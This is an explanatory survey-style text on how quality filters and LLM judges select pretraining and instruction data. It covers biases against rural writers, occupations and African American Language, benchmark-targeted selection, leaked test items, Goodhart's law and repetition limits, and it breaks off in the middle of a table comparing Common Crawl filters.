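All model judges tend to prefer answers that are longer, look authoritative and are well formatted, according to *From Generation to Judgment* (2024), a survey of research on such judges. Some also prefer their own output. *Preference Leakage* (2025) reports that this preference can extend to models trained on that output. In its experiments, judges favoured student models trained on data from another model in the judge's series, with an average bias score of 8.9%, compared with 2.8% for data from a different series. The score reached 19.3% when the students learned from a model that had itself learned from the judge. These experiments varied which model wrote the training data. A model that only selects the data might pass on its preferences in the same way, but probably less strongly, since it can only choose among existing answers.

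An experiment by Zhao and colleagues shows how much presentation can matter. They prompted GPT-3.5 to rewrite their 1,000 long answers while preserving the content, and suggested adjusting the level of detail and adding bullet points. Training on the rewritten answers instead of the originals raised the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 3.2% to 6.0%, even though the model's answers became slightly shorter. The grader's bias toward certain styles can't explain all of the gain, because the model also improved on benchmarks with fixed correct answers. But this mostly stylistic change affected the grade more than the choice between long and top-rated answers did.

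Circularity doesn't entirely explain the AlpaGasus result either, because people also preferred the filtered model. When Chen and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude 2 instead of ChatGPT to score the data, the model trained on the selected data still beat the one trained on all of Alpaca on three of four test sets. But models from different companies may all give high scores to long, tidy answers, so changing the scorer removes only part of the problem.

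A different kind of test is a better check, and its results often differ. Diddee and Ippolito also used IFEval, which applies rules to check whether an answer meets a prompt's stated requirements. For their smallest selections, success on IFEval was only weakly related to success on AlpacaEval. For their largest, the correlation was almost negative.

### Answers written by people and answers written by models

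Most of the datasets in these experiments contain answers written by a model, so a filter can only choose among things that model tends to write. A model trained on Alpaca imitates text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had already tuned with RLHF to produce answers that people rate highly. Selection for a score therefore began before anyone filtered the data, and even a model trained on all of Alpaca doesn't imitate people. The same is largely true of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT that Xia and colleagues used, because people wrote the instructions but the training loss covers only the answers.

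The argument for filtering such data is that text-davinci-003 made many mistakes, and filtering by accuracy rating should remove some of them. Chen and colleagues applied the same threshold to a version of Alpaca in which GPT-4 had answered the same instructions. ChatGPT rated 26% of GPT-4's answers 4.5 or higher, compared with 18% of text-davinci-003's, as one would expect if the ratings partly reflect the answering model's ability.

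Dolly differs in that people wrote its answers. ChatGPT scored 2,996 of the 15,000 answers, or 20%, at 4.5 or higher. GPT-4 preferred the model trained on this selection to one trained on the whole dataset. Some of the rejected answers were presumably wrong or careless. Others may have been brief, informal or opinionated, as human answers often are, and a judge biased toward long, well-formatted text would tend to give those low scores too. None of these studies had people check a random sample of the rejected answers to find out how many were bad.

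Human selection can push in the same direction. Zhou and colleagues wanted LIMA's demonstrations to sound like a helpful AI assistant. They removed first-person answers from Stack Exchange and wrote their own examples in a uniform tone, often acknowledging the question before answering it. They avoided relying on Reddit's votes because the most popular comments are often sarcastic or joking. People wrote nearly all of LIMA's training data, but the researchers had removed much of what distinguishes a forum user from an assistant.

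## Whose writing the filters keep

How people write depends on where they grew up, what they do for a living and whom they are writing for. A filter that scores style or subject therefore favors some groups of writers over others, even though it has no information about the writers themselves. Researchers have measured this by running filters on text whose writers they know something about, and by searching finished datasets for particular varieties of English.

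### High school newspapers

For *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, which later work builds on, researchers replicated GPT-3's filter. They first looked at who produced the filter's reference corpus, which includes Wikipedia and OpenWebText, an open recreation of OpenAI's WebText. Wikipedia's editors are disproportionately men and less likely to come from rural areas. In OpenWebText, 1% of the 311,000 web domains supply 75% of the documents, and the BBC and the *Guardian* supply the most. Because the filter favors text that resembles this corpus, the researchers expected it to give lower scores to writing from poorer, rural and less educated areas.

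To test this, the researchers needed one kind of text that people write all over the country, and they chose high school newspapers. They collected 910,000 articles from 1,410 US schools that used the same website template. The replica scored each article from 0 to 1. The researchers then matched 968 of the schools to government data on each school and its surroundings. They fitted a linear regression, which estimates how the average score changes with one factor when the others stay fixed.

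| Difference between two schools | Estimated difference in average score |
|---|---|
| County entirely rural instead of entirely urban | −0.069 |
| All local adults have a college degree instead of none | +0.059 |
| Twice the median home value | +0.010 |
| Twice as many students | +0.006 |
| Public instead of private | +0.015 |

All five estimates are statistically significant, but each is small. They matter more in combination, because the same places tend to be rural, poor and short of graduates. Take two invented public schools. One has 300 students, in a county that is 80% rural, where 15% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $100,000. The other has 1,200 students, in a county with no rural population, where 55% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $400,000. The predicted gap between their average scores is

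0.8 × 0.069 + 0.4 × 0.059 + 2 × 0.010 + 2 × 0.006 ≈ 0.11

GPT-3's random threshold would have magnified a gap of this size. It kept about 0.65% of articles with a score of 0.25 and about 1.2% of those with a score of 0.36, a rate 1.8 times as high.

Still, all these factors together explain only 14% of the variation between schools (R² = 0.14), so a school's location is a poor guide to its score. The factors are also hard to separate. When the researchers added the 2016 Republican vote share, it had a strong negative association with the score, and the effects of home values and rural population were no longer significant. When they instead added each school's racial makeup, the shares of Black and Hispanic students had no significant effect. The share of Asian students had a positive effect, perhaps because that share is higher where homes cost more. The evidence is therefore stronger for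 the general pattern than for any single factor in the table.

Subject and style had larger effects. In a separate regression on 10,000 opinion pieces, articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher (on a scale of 100) than articles about food, and articles about sports scored 25 points higher. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, and doubling the length raised it by 9. The regression on schools did not control for subject, so if students in wealthy suburbs write more about national politics, that explains part of the gap between schools.

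The sample covers only schools with a website and an archive, so it isn't representative of US schools. Teachers also probably edited some of the articles. The researchers suspect that including the poorest and wealthiest schools would extend the trend, but they could not test that.

### Other standards of quality

A lower score for rural newspapers would be less troubling if their articles were worse. Nobody rated the articles independently, but the researchers compared the filter's scores with three other standards.

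The first was accuracy. They scored 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers consider reliable and 7,700 from outlets considered unreliable, and found no significant difference between the two sets of scores.

They also scored 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language. The filter's score had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' grade and depended far more on the essay question. For an essay with a middling grade, the regression predicts a score of 0.74 if the question is whether advertisements make products seem better than they are, and at most 0.21 for any of the other seven questions. A better or worse grade changes the prediction by about 0.04. One of the low-scoring questions is whether it is best to travel in a group, which people tend to answer from personal experience.

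Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays also scored lower than Pulitzer-winning fiction and non-fiction, and even lower than a collection of self-published fan fiction.

These results make it hard to defend the filter's scores as a measure of good writing in any ordinary sense. They don't show that the filter failed at its job, since OpenAI didn't design it to check facts or judge poems.

The researchers say the filter measures a language ideology, a sociolinguistic term for a set of common, often unspoken beliefs about language that people use to justify how a society uses it. One example is the belief that newspaper English is correct and that other varieties are careless versions of it. The developers of the filter, a logistic regression, ranked some people's English above others' when they chose which texts to label as positive examples. According to the researchers, every choice of text does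 this to some degree, so no corpus is general-purpose. They apply the point to their own comparisons too, noting that white writers had won 84% of Pulitzer Prizes since 1918, and that men had won the same share.

Some choices of reference text are less arbitrary than others. A developer building a tool to summarize court rulings has a good reason to prefer legal prose. The argument is stronger against developers who call their reference text "high quality" without saying what it is for, as Brown and colleagues and Wenzek and colleagues both did with Wikipedia.

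### Ten filters and ten million websites

Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, extended the question from school newspapers, a narrow genre, to 10.3 million websites. They extracted occupations, locations and subjects from the pages on which site owners describe themselves, then ran ten filters on another page chosen at random from each site.

Four of the filters were versions of the GPT-3 classifier that differed only in their reference corpus. For each one, the researchers identified which pages it would keep if it kept only the top-scoring 10%, and which it would remove if it removed only the bottom-scoring 10%. If scores were unrelated to occupation, the filter would keep about 10% of each occupation's pages in the first case and remove about 10% in the second.

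| Reference corpus | Most often in the top 10% | Most often in the bottom 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, linked web pages and books (as for GPT-3) | Correspondents (38%), game developers (37%) | Home inspectors (33%), realtors (24%) |
| Web pages linked from Reddit | Game developers (43%), game designers (39%) | Home inspectors (31%), residential specialists (27%) |
| Web pages that Wikipedia cites | Correspondents (32%), mayors (30%) | Quilters (25%), home inspectors (24%) |
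| Wikipedia alone | Laureates (35%), sopranos (33%) | Wedding planners (21%), home inspectors (20%) |

These differences are larger than those between schools, and they change with the reference corpus. Reddit's users share links about software and games, so a classifier trained on those links gives high scores to pages by people who make games. Wikipedia has many articles on classical music, which probably explains the high scores of sopranos' pages. When Wikipedia is the only reference, about a fifth of the pages by people who call themselves "momma" or "mama" score in the bottom 10%.

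Lucy and colleagues conclude that these classifiers partly filter by subject. In their regressions, many subjects had a stronger effect on the score than the continent a site came from or whether an individual or an organization ran it. Pages by people in high-scoring occupations scored even higher when they used more of their occupation's vocabulary. For the lowest-scoring occupations, such as home inspector, using more of it either made no difference or lowered the score further.

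All four classifiers, and a perplexity filter trained on Wikipedia, also gave lower scores to pages by people in less prestigious occupations. The effect was statistically significant but small.

Two of the results suggest that power does not always help a website pass the filters. Every filter favoured individuals over organizations, although the researchers had expected the opposite because organizations can pay for professional writing and editing. A widely used set of rules that DeepMind wrote for its Gopher model, for example, removed 28.3% of organizations' pages and 25.9% of individuals'. Many organizations' pages are short, repetitive product listings, but individuals kept their advantage under nearly every filter even when the researchers compared pages on the same subject. The researchers also found no significant relationship between a country's wealth and the scores of its websites.

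The study tested each filter alone, whereas real pipelines apply several in sequence. The pages had already passed a lenient check that they were in English. The study also left out race and gender, which people state less often on such pages and which the researchers did not want to guess.

### C4's list of banned words

Some filters are just word lists. To build the web corpus C4, its developers deleted every page that contained any word on the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", regardless of the page's other content (keep(x) = 0 in the notation used earlier). The list's compilers had originally made it to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions.

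In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt C4 with and without its word blocklist. They found that the list removed 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens, so the deleted pages were on average over three times as long as the pages that remained. Longer pages are more likely to contain a listed word, so a rule meant to catch obscenity also removes long pages at a higher rate.

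The researchers sorted 100,000 of the deleted pages into 50 clusters of similar text. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were mainly sexual. Others covered science, medicine, law and politics. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were more likely to be deleted than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. In a sample of 50 deleted pages mentioning "lesbian" or "gay", most were the kind of page the rule was meant to catch, but a large share were neither offensive nor sexual (22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay"). Several of these discussed subjects such as same-sex marriage.

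To measure how filtering affects different dialects, Dodge and colleagues used a detector that estimates the probability that a text belongs to each of several varieties of English. Other researchers had trained the detector on 60 million tweets, using each tweet's location and the racial composition of the area.

| Most likely variety, according to the detector | Share of pages that the word list removed |
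|---|---|
| African American Language (AAL) | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

The list includes a slur that some Black speakers have reclaimed and that is less offensive when they use it. The filter doesn't account for who is speaking, so it removes a page where a Black writer uses the word among friends as well as a racist page that contains it. The detector classified 97.8% of the filtered C4 as white-aligned English and 0.07% as AAL.

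### African American Language in newer datasets

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, used the same detector to search twelve pretraining datasets. These are some of the results.

| Dataset | Share of documents classified as AAL |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | 0.18% |
| RefinedWeb | 0.12% |
| C4 without the word list | 0.11% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.01% |
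| RedPajama (first version) | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

The share of AAL in RedPajama-v2, a lightly filtered pool, is about 200 times that in FineWeb-Edu. That ratio reflects differences between the two collections as well as filtering, and the RedPajama-v2 figure comes from a sample with a margin of error of 0.09 points. Comparing FineWeb with FineWeb-Edu is more informative because FineWeb-Edu was selected from FineWeb. The AAL share is about thirty times smaller in FineWeb-Edu than in FineWeb, and the two shares would be equal if the educational classifier had kept AAL and other English at the same rate.

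The researchers also tested 16 filters, including language detectors and toxicity classifiers as well as quality filters. They took about 235,000 texts from RedPajama-v2 that the detector classified as AAL with a probability of at least 0.8, and an equal number it classified as white mainstream English. This is the variety associated with white Americans and found, for example, on Wikipedia. Thirteen of the filters gave higher average scores to the mainstream texts.

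All of these results depend on the detector, which was unreliable on web pages. Deas and colleagues had three native speakers of AAL, all with some training in linguistics, read 1,054 of the texts it had picked out of C4. The annotators found features of AAL in 45% of the texts to which the detector gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those to which it gave at least 0.9. Many of the false hits were lists of search terms or names of rappers, whose words a detector trained on tweets associates with AAL.

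The comparison of the 16 filters used only texts with probabilities of 0.8 or more. In C4, fewer than a third of the texts in that range were genuine. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, most of the "AAL" texts in the comparison contained no AAL, and many of them may have deserved low scores. The "AAL" texts were also shorter than the mainstream ones, averaging about 510 against 785, and the school newspaper study found that shorter articles score lower. The same doubt applies to the 42% that Dodge and colleagues reported for C4.

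The researchers also used a separate tool to look for 17 grammatical features of AAL, such as the missing verb in "he at home", so this evidence depends less on that detector. Every feature was less common after the word list was used to remove pages, and the missing verb, which had been the most common, declined far more than others. Filtering seems to have changed the mix of AAL features as well as the amount of AAL. The researchers think this could affect some speakers more than others, because the use of these features varies with region and class.

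Two of the three exceptions among the 16 filters used Wikipedia as their reference corpus, although an encyclopedia might seem the strictest standard. These filters may be responding to subject rather than dialect. In their results on websites, Lucy and colleagues found that a Wikipedia classifier favours pages about music, and many of the texts that the detector labels as AAL are about hip hop. The filters' preference for AAL also did not guarantee much of it in a finished dataset. The first RedPajama's developers used a Wikipedia-like classifier, yet only FineWeb-Edu had a smaller share of AAL.

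The pool of text may matter more than the filter. Deas and colleagues gave the 16 filters three kinds of AAL, and 11 filters scored conversation transcripts higher than tweets or song lyrics. A model would need everyday speech to understand its users, and most filters would keep it fairly readily. But the web contains few such transcripts, and the AAL it does contain is often of another kind. At least 12% of the C4 texts that the detector labelled as AAL shared passages with hip hop lyrics. The annotators judged that 51% of the texts in which they found AAL features were probably not by a native speaker. Most of those did not seem to be written by a person, and some came from companies imitating AAL in their advertising.

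### English from other countries

Before any quality filter runs, developers of English datasets remove pages in other languages, using an automatic detector that gives each page a probability of being English. C4's developers, for instance, kept only pages scored at 99% or higher.

Lucy and colleagues tested four such detectors on pages that were already likely to be English. The detectors often gave low scores to pages from Asia, and one was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. This is partly because many East Asian sites are product catalogues, which score badly everywhere. But Asia still had the lowest scores of any continent after the researchers controlled for subject and page length.

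They found two further causes. The detectors sometimes mistook English sentences for another language when the sentences contained local names of people, places or products. Other pages mixed languages, for example by giving the same notice in English and Chinese. Pages by writers who mix languages may fail a test that assumes one language per page, even if the writers are fluent in English.

The finished datasets contain very little from some large English-speaking countries. For every 1,000 pages hosted in the United States, Dodge and colleagues estimated that C4 has 34 hosted in India, one in the Philippines, and fewer than one each in Pakistan and Nigeria. Hosting location is weak evidence of where authors live, since many sites use servers abroad. The figures also combine the effects of what people publish, what Common Crawl collects and what the filters remove.

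The TOEFL essays are only weak evidence that filters disfavor non-native English. The filter gave most of them low scores, but all the writers were learners, so we can't tell whether native speakers would have scored higher on the same questions.

### Effects on the trained model

Counting the pages a filter removes is easier than measuring how their removal affects the model. Dodge and colleagues predict that models trained on data like C4 will perform poorly on text from and about minority groups, but they did not test this by training models with and without the deleted pages.

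An early experiment on a related problem supports the prediction. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tried four methods to make GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, produce less offensive text. One resembles data filtering because it trains the model further on comments that people had labelled non-toxic. The other three use a classifier or a second model to steer the output or choose among several outputs.

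The researchers measured perplexity on inoffensive tweets in AAL and on versions of the same tweets in white-aligned English, so the two sets differed in dialect but not in content. The original model's perplexity was already about three times as high on the AAL versions. Detoxification widened the gap, and the ratio rose to nearly 400 with the strongest settings of one steering method. Another method raised perplexity by a factor of 4.3 on inoffensive tweets that mentioned a minority identity, with words such as "gay" or "Muslim", compared with 2.1 on inoffensive tweets in white-aligned English.

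Xu and colleagues also had crowd workers compare the detoxified models' text with the original model's. When the opening words were in AAL, the quality fell further and the detoxified models were especially likely to change the subject. The comparison used only 50 openings in each variety.

They trace the problem to the labels. Annotators who don't know AAL often mistake it for abuse, and much real abuse is about minorities, so a classifier trained on the labelled data learns to associate toxicity with the dialect and with identity words. The same could happen with any score that people or models assign to text, including a quality score.

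The experiment is still only indirect evidence about quality filtering, because it altered a finished model instead of its pretraining data and selected for politeness rather than quality. Its results and the thirtyfold fall in the share of AAL from FineWeb to FineWeb-Edu make it plausible that strict quality filtering leaves a model worse at handling AAL. But the share of AAL in a dataset isn't enough to determine how much worse a model trained on it would be, or how often that model would misunderstand a user who writes in AAL.

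### The case for standard prose

Developers can reasonably reply that they want a model that writes clear, standard English because most of its users want that, and that filtering improves benchmark results. Filtering can help in other languages too. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) reports that German models trained repeatedly on a small, strictly filtered dataset consistently did better than models trained once on a larger, more varied one. The advantage held even after seven passes through the smaller dataset.

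Finch and colleagues (2025), whom Deas and colleagues cite, found that African American users prefer chatbots that answer in mainstream English. Many speakers would probably find it patronizing or worse if a company's chatbot imitated their dialect. Writers also don't always lose by having their work filtered out, since some would rather keep it out of training data altogether, as Lucy and colleagues point out.

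This reply is more convincing about what a model should write than about what it should be able to read. A user who writes in AAL wants the assistant to understand the message, even if it answers in standard English. Developers can treat reading and writing separately. If Zhou and colleagues are right that a model learns most of its abilities in pretraining and its manner of answering afterwards, a company could pretrain on many varieties of English and then teach the model to answer in one.

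A preference for standard prose also doesn't explain most of what these filters remove. An article about food can be as well written as one about an election, and a home inspector's website may be in good English. The Wikipedia-style rewriting test showed that presentation alone can lift a page over the threshold, and the results here show that subject can too. Benchmarks are unlikely to reveal what is lost. Deas and colleagues note that the tests developers use to choose their data contain hardly any AAL, so filtering out all of it would probably lower scores very little.

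The benefit of strict filtering may also depend on the size of the training run. Mohri and colleagues found that unfiltered Common Crawl can produce better models than the standard filtered versions if the model is large enough and trains for long enough.

Loosening the filter wouldn't by itself give a model a good knowledge of AAL, though, because it would let in more of what the crawl contains, including song lyrics, advertising copy and lists of rappers' names. Even after C4's word list had been applied, the annotators judged about a quarter of the remaining AAL texts to reinforce stereotypes, though they rarely agreed on which ones. Deas and colleagues recommend that developers work with AAL speakers to choose sources of natural AAL, and warn that collecting more of it without the speakers' consent could put their privacy at risk.

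## When stricter filtering stops helping

After scoring the pool, a developer still has to choose what fraction to keep. Developers usually choose it by benchmark results, as Penedo and colleagues did for FineWeb-Edu. The quality score then serves as a proxy for benchmark results, which are themselves a proxy for how useful the finished model will be.

### Selecting pages that resemble benchmark questions

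Mizrahi and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, selected pages for their similarity to benchmark questions instead of for quality. They computed embeddings for a sample of 10 million web pages and for over 14,000 benchmark questions, then ranked the pages by similarity to each question. A page's score depends on its best rank for any question, so a page very close to one question scores higher than a page fairly close to many. They then trained a fastText classifier to recognize the top 10% of the sample and used it to score the rest of the pool. The selected pages are mostly not copies of benchmark questions. Even the top-ranked pages had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to their closest question, where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction.

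The researchers made one selection for ten standard benchmarks, including MMLU and ARC, and another for 39 different benchmarks. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens from each, and did the same with pages chosen by DCLM's classifier. All three filters kept the top 10% of the same pool.

| Pages selected by | Average on the ten benchmarks | Average on the 39 others |
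|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the ten benchmarks | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| Similarity to the 39 others | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| DCLM's classifier | 64.8 | 46.3 |

Selecting for the ten benchmarks gave the best result on those ten and the worst on the rest. Mizrahi and colleagues interpret this as an example of Goodhart's law, because the ten benchmarks stopped being a good guide to general ability once the researchers selected for them.

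The reversal also held on a second pool, but the 39 benchmarks are not a neutral measure of general ability. They come from the test suite that Li and colleagues assembled for DCLM and used to choose their classifier. The data selection for the 39 benchmarks also had access to the test questions. Each filter in the table therefore does well on the tests that shaped it. This fits Goodhart's law, but it doesn't show which of the three models people would find most useful.

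Narrower targets produce sharper trade-offs. In a smaller experiment, a model trained on data selected only for HellaSwag, a test of choosing the likeliest ending to a description, scored 61.5% on HellaSwag but 28.7% on MMLU, which is little better than guessing. Selecting data only for MMLU gave 53.0% on MMLU and 50.8% on HellaSwag.

Different filters choose largely different pages, even near the top of their rankings, which suggests that they don't measure a single underlying scale of quality. Only 19% of the pages in the three filters' top tenths were common to all three. The DCLM classifier and the selection for 39 benchmarks shared 32% of their pages, yet the models trained on the two sets performed almost identically.

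The researchers also replaced the benchmark questions with other reference texts. Training on pages similar to a collection of generated mathematics problems gave an average score of 60.4 on the ten benchmarks, compared with 56.0 without filtering and 55.9 for pages similar to Wikipedia. Pages similar to OpenHermes and ELI5, DCLM's reference corpus, gave 60.2. Few of the benchmark questions are about mathematics, so the short problem-and-answer format may matter as much as the subject.

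### Fluent text and leaked questions

Benchmarks might also undervalue good writing. Godey and colleagues built GAPERON partly to avoid tuning their data to exams, and they report that filtering for linguistic quality made the models' text more fluent but lowered their benchmark scores. Their 8-billion-parameter model scored 52% on MMLU, compared with 63% for OLMo 2 and 65% for Llama 3.1 at similar sizes. They also had the models continue several hundred texts of various kinds and used a larger Llama model to judge the results. On scientific abstracts newer than any of the models' training data, the judge preferred GAPERON's continuations to those of both other models, although GAPERON did worse on science benchmarks.

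This comparison doesn't isolate the filter's effect. A Llama model also supplied the ratings behind GAPERON's filter, so the filter and the judge may favor the same kinds of text. Llama 3.1 was trained on 15 trillion tokens and GAPERON on four trillion, at least a quarter of them French. Godey and colleagues list several untested choices that could have lowered the scores, such as storing numbers with less precision during training, though they doubt these mattered much.

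Their preliminary test suggests that the filter was not the main cause. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on equal amounts of text from different selections. FineWeb-Edu and the top 10% of text by their linguistic score gave the strongest results on five benchmarks, and they used both in the final mix. The five did not include MMLU, so the filter may still have lowered scores on it.

Another experiment by Godey and colleagues shows how a filter can raise benchmark scores without improving the model. Test questions leak onto the web, and a filter that favours exam-like text will also favour the leaked questions. The researchers hid 35 benchmark items with their solutions among 99,965 ordinary web pages and scored everything with four classifiers. DCLM's classifier placed every item from MMLU and from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in the top 5%. FineWeb-Edu's classifier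 also ranked such items high, while GAPERON's did not rank them especially high. If developers keep only the top 5% by DCLM's score, leaked MMLU and GSM8K items become about twenty times as common in the training data as they were in the pool.

OLMo 2's training data, which includes DCLM text, contains 24% of MMLU's questions word for word, compared with 1% in its predecessor's. Some of these matches are harmless, because a generic question such as "Which of the following statements is true?" can turn up anywhere.

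But leakage probably explains little of the benefit of filtering. Removing overlaps didn't lower DCLM's MMLU score, and it changed Mizrahi and colleagues' average by only 0.2 points. Godey and colleagues deliberately trained a version of GAPERON on the test sets. To match the benchmark average of Qwen2, a strong model of similar size, they had to make test questions 16% of the final training mix, far more than any filter would let through by accident.

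### Gao's experiment

In 2021, Gao tested whether stricter filtering keeps improving a model. He copied GPT-3's method, including its random threshold, and used a classifier trained to tell OpenWebText2 from raw Common Crawl. He tried six settings, which discarded between 41% and 93% of the documents. He ran the stricter filters over more of the crawl to collect 40 gigabytes of filtered text at each setting, so every model trained on the same amount. The models had 1.3 billion parameters, and he tested them on 13 tasks.

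Average accuracy rose and then fell as the filter became stricter. On almost every task, the best model did not come from the strictest filter, which was still more lenient than OpenAI's. The best setting varied between tasks, and several tasks showed no clear trend because the models scored close to chance or the results were too noisy. Gao's error bars account for the choice of test questions but not for random differences between training runs.

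He suspected that the filter was discarding good text that didn't resemble OpenWebText2. To check, he trained a second classifier to tell books from OpenWebText and applied it to each training set. The share of book-like documents stayed roughly constant until the filter discarded about 60% of the pool, then dropped sharply. The share of text resembling PubMed abstracts, which summarize medical papers, declined even earlier. Scores fell later on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage from a novel, and on PubmedQA, which asks questions about medical research.

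Gao reasoned that a filter for general quality should raise the share of book-like text, because bad web pages look nothing like books. But his second classifier was trained only to distinguish books from OpenWebText. As a filter selects for OpenWebText's features, that classifier will tend to label less of the text as books, even if quality doesn't fall. The result shows that the filter shifted the data towards one kind of good text and away from others, but not that the surviving pages were worse written.

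### Four ways a proxy can fail

Gao's tentative explanation is "regressional" Goodhart. The term comes from David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, who divided the failures of proxies into four kinds, listed below with examples from data filtering.

| Kind | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The score contains random error, so high scores are partly luck | A judge happens to rate an average page too high |
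| Extremal | The score tracks quality on ordinary documents but not at the extreme | Lists of scholarly terms get higher scores than any real article |
| Causal | The score and quality usually go together, but raising the score doesn't raise quality | Rewriting a tea review in Wikipedia's style lifts it over the threshold |
| Adversarial | Someone who knows the score exploits it | A propagandist writes pages designed to pass the filter |

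Regressional failure can't by itself produce the fall that Gao observed. Suppose that score and quality both follow a normal distribution, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the correlation ρ between them is 0.5. If a filter keeps the top fraction k, the average quality of the surviving documents is

mean quality = ρ · φ(z) / k

where z is the threshold and φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at that point. The factor φ(z)/k is the average score of the survivors.

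| Retained fraction | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 0.88 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 1.33 |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 1.68 |

As the filter gets stricter, the scores overstate the quality of the retained documents by more, about 0.9 standard deviations when 10% of documents are kept and 1.7 when 0.1% are kept. Each stricter cut still improves the data. With a fixed threshold at Gao's retained fractions, average quality would rise from 0.33 to 0.96. With a lower correlation, it would rise more slowly. More generally, as long as documents with higher scores are better on average, a stricter cut raises average quality, no matter how noisy the score is.

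An extremal failure can make average quality fall as the filter gets stricter. Suppose a pool of a million documents follows the same pattern, except that 5,000 are worthless imitations with a quality of −1, all scoring at least three standard deviations above the mean. They are so rare that the overall correlation between score and quality hardly changes, and a developer who checked the classifier on a random sample of the pool would probably miss the problem. In the top 10%, they make up one document in twenty, and average quality is 0.79. In the top 1%, they make up half, and average quality is 0.22.

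Accuracy can also fall when every surviving document is excellent, because a document's value depends on what else is in the training set. A model trained on ten thousand good explanations of photosynthesis gains little from another one and may gain much more from a novel. Gao's figures on books and medical abstracts fit this explanation best. His own explanation, that the classifier's features correlate with quality only by accident, also involves more than random error. He didn't inspect the top-scoring documents, so an extremal failure could have contributed.

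Later experiments suggest that the turning point depends on the classifier. OpenWebText2, which supplied Gao's positive examples, gave the worst results of the four reference corpora that Li and colleagues compared. With better reference corpora, Nait Saada and colleagues mostly saw benchmark accuracy rise up to their strictest cuts, even as the loss on the reference corpus fell and then rose. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) filtered DCLM-Baseline a second time. They ranked its documents by classifier score and by number of copies on the web, and judged each document by the worse of its two ranks. They kept 138 billion of 3.8 trillion tokens, less than 4%. A seven-billion-parameter model trained on this selection scored 46.0% on MMLU, compared with 42.2% for one trained on a random sample of the same size. Its average score on 22 tasks was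 46.1, compared with 44.4.

Part of the reason may be that low-quality text is less likely to pass a filter that requires a high rank on two different measures than one that uses a single score. The experiment also shows that keeping a fraction well below Gao's needn't do harm when plenty of text remains to train on.

### Strict filters run out of text

The stricter a filter is, the sooner training uses up the documents that passed. After that, training has to repeat the same documents, and each repetition improves the model less. At some point, training on a worse document that is new to the model becomes more useful than repeating a good one it has already been trained on many times.

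Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) showed in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* that a strict filter can stop helping as training goes on. They trained CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, on data from a pool of 128 million pairs. A popular filter kept the 10% whose captions matched their images best according to an existing model. After 128 million training examples, counting repeats, the filter raised average accuracy on 18 tasks by 7.5 points over the unfiltered pool. Its advantage shrank with further training, and beyond about 450 million examples the unfiltered pool gave better results. By then, the model trained on filtered data had seen each pair more than thirty times.

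They model the decline as a half-life:

utility at viewing k + 1 = initial utility · (1/2)^(k/τ)

Here k is the number of times the model has already seen the example, and τ is the number of repetitions that halves its utility. If a good example starts out three times as useful as an ordinary one and τ is 5, its utility on the ninth viewing is 3 · (1/2)^(8/5), or about 0.99, slightly less than that of a fresh ordinary example.

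By this argument, even a filter that measured quality perfectly would become too strict once training was long enough. So when a strict filter does worse than a looser one in a long training run, that alone is not evidence of Goodhart's law.

The exact crossing point doesn't apply to language models. CLIP learns by comparing the pairs within a batch, so a pool ten times as large offers about a hundred times as many comparisons. Goyal and colleagues note that the crossing might then come much later. CLIP models also commonly train for 30 or 40 passes over their data, while language models rarely make more than three or four.

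Fang and colleagues found that language models tolerate more repetition than that. They compared ten passes over DCLM-Baseline with one pass over RefinedWeb, the dataset ten times larger from which the DCLM classifier had selected it. Ten passes over the smaller dataset gave better benchmark results at every training budget they tried, if they increased weight decay, a setting that pulls a model's parameters towards zero during training and discourages memorizing. For a 12.6-billion-parameter model, ten passes instead of one lowered the average benchmark score from 0.550 to 0.489 at the usual weight decay. Doubling the weight decay raised the ten-pass score to 0.523.

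If a developer has far more computing power than text, the researchers expect training on a few repetitions of the larger dataset to work better than training on many repetitions of the more strictly filtered DCLM-Baseline. They therefore don't conclude that DCLM-Baseline is better in every case.

Mizrahi and colleagues measured how the best fraction of the pool to keep changes with the size of the training run, expressed in FLOPs (the number of arithmetic operations that training takes). At 10²⁰ FLOPs, keeping the top 3% worked best. At 10²³, their fitted curves put the best fraction at 30%, but this is an extrapolation from models trained with at most about 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs. The shift appeared even when no model read a document twice, so repetition can't be the only cause. Larger models may be able to learn from a wider range of text.

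A threshold tuned on small models is therefore likely to be too strict for a large one. Developers usually tune on small models because trials on large ones would cost too much.

### Training on the whole crawl

Mohri and colleagues asked whether a developer with unlimited computing power should filter at all. They drew a sample of about 670 million tokens from pre-2023 Common Crawl data and made five filtered versions of it.

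| Filter | What it keeps | Share kept | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Pages with at least two common English words such as "the" | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Repetition | Pages without too many repeated lines or phrases | 45.3% | 304 million |
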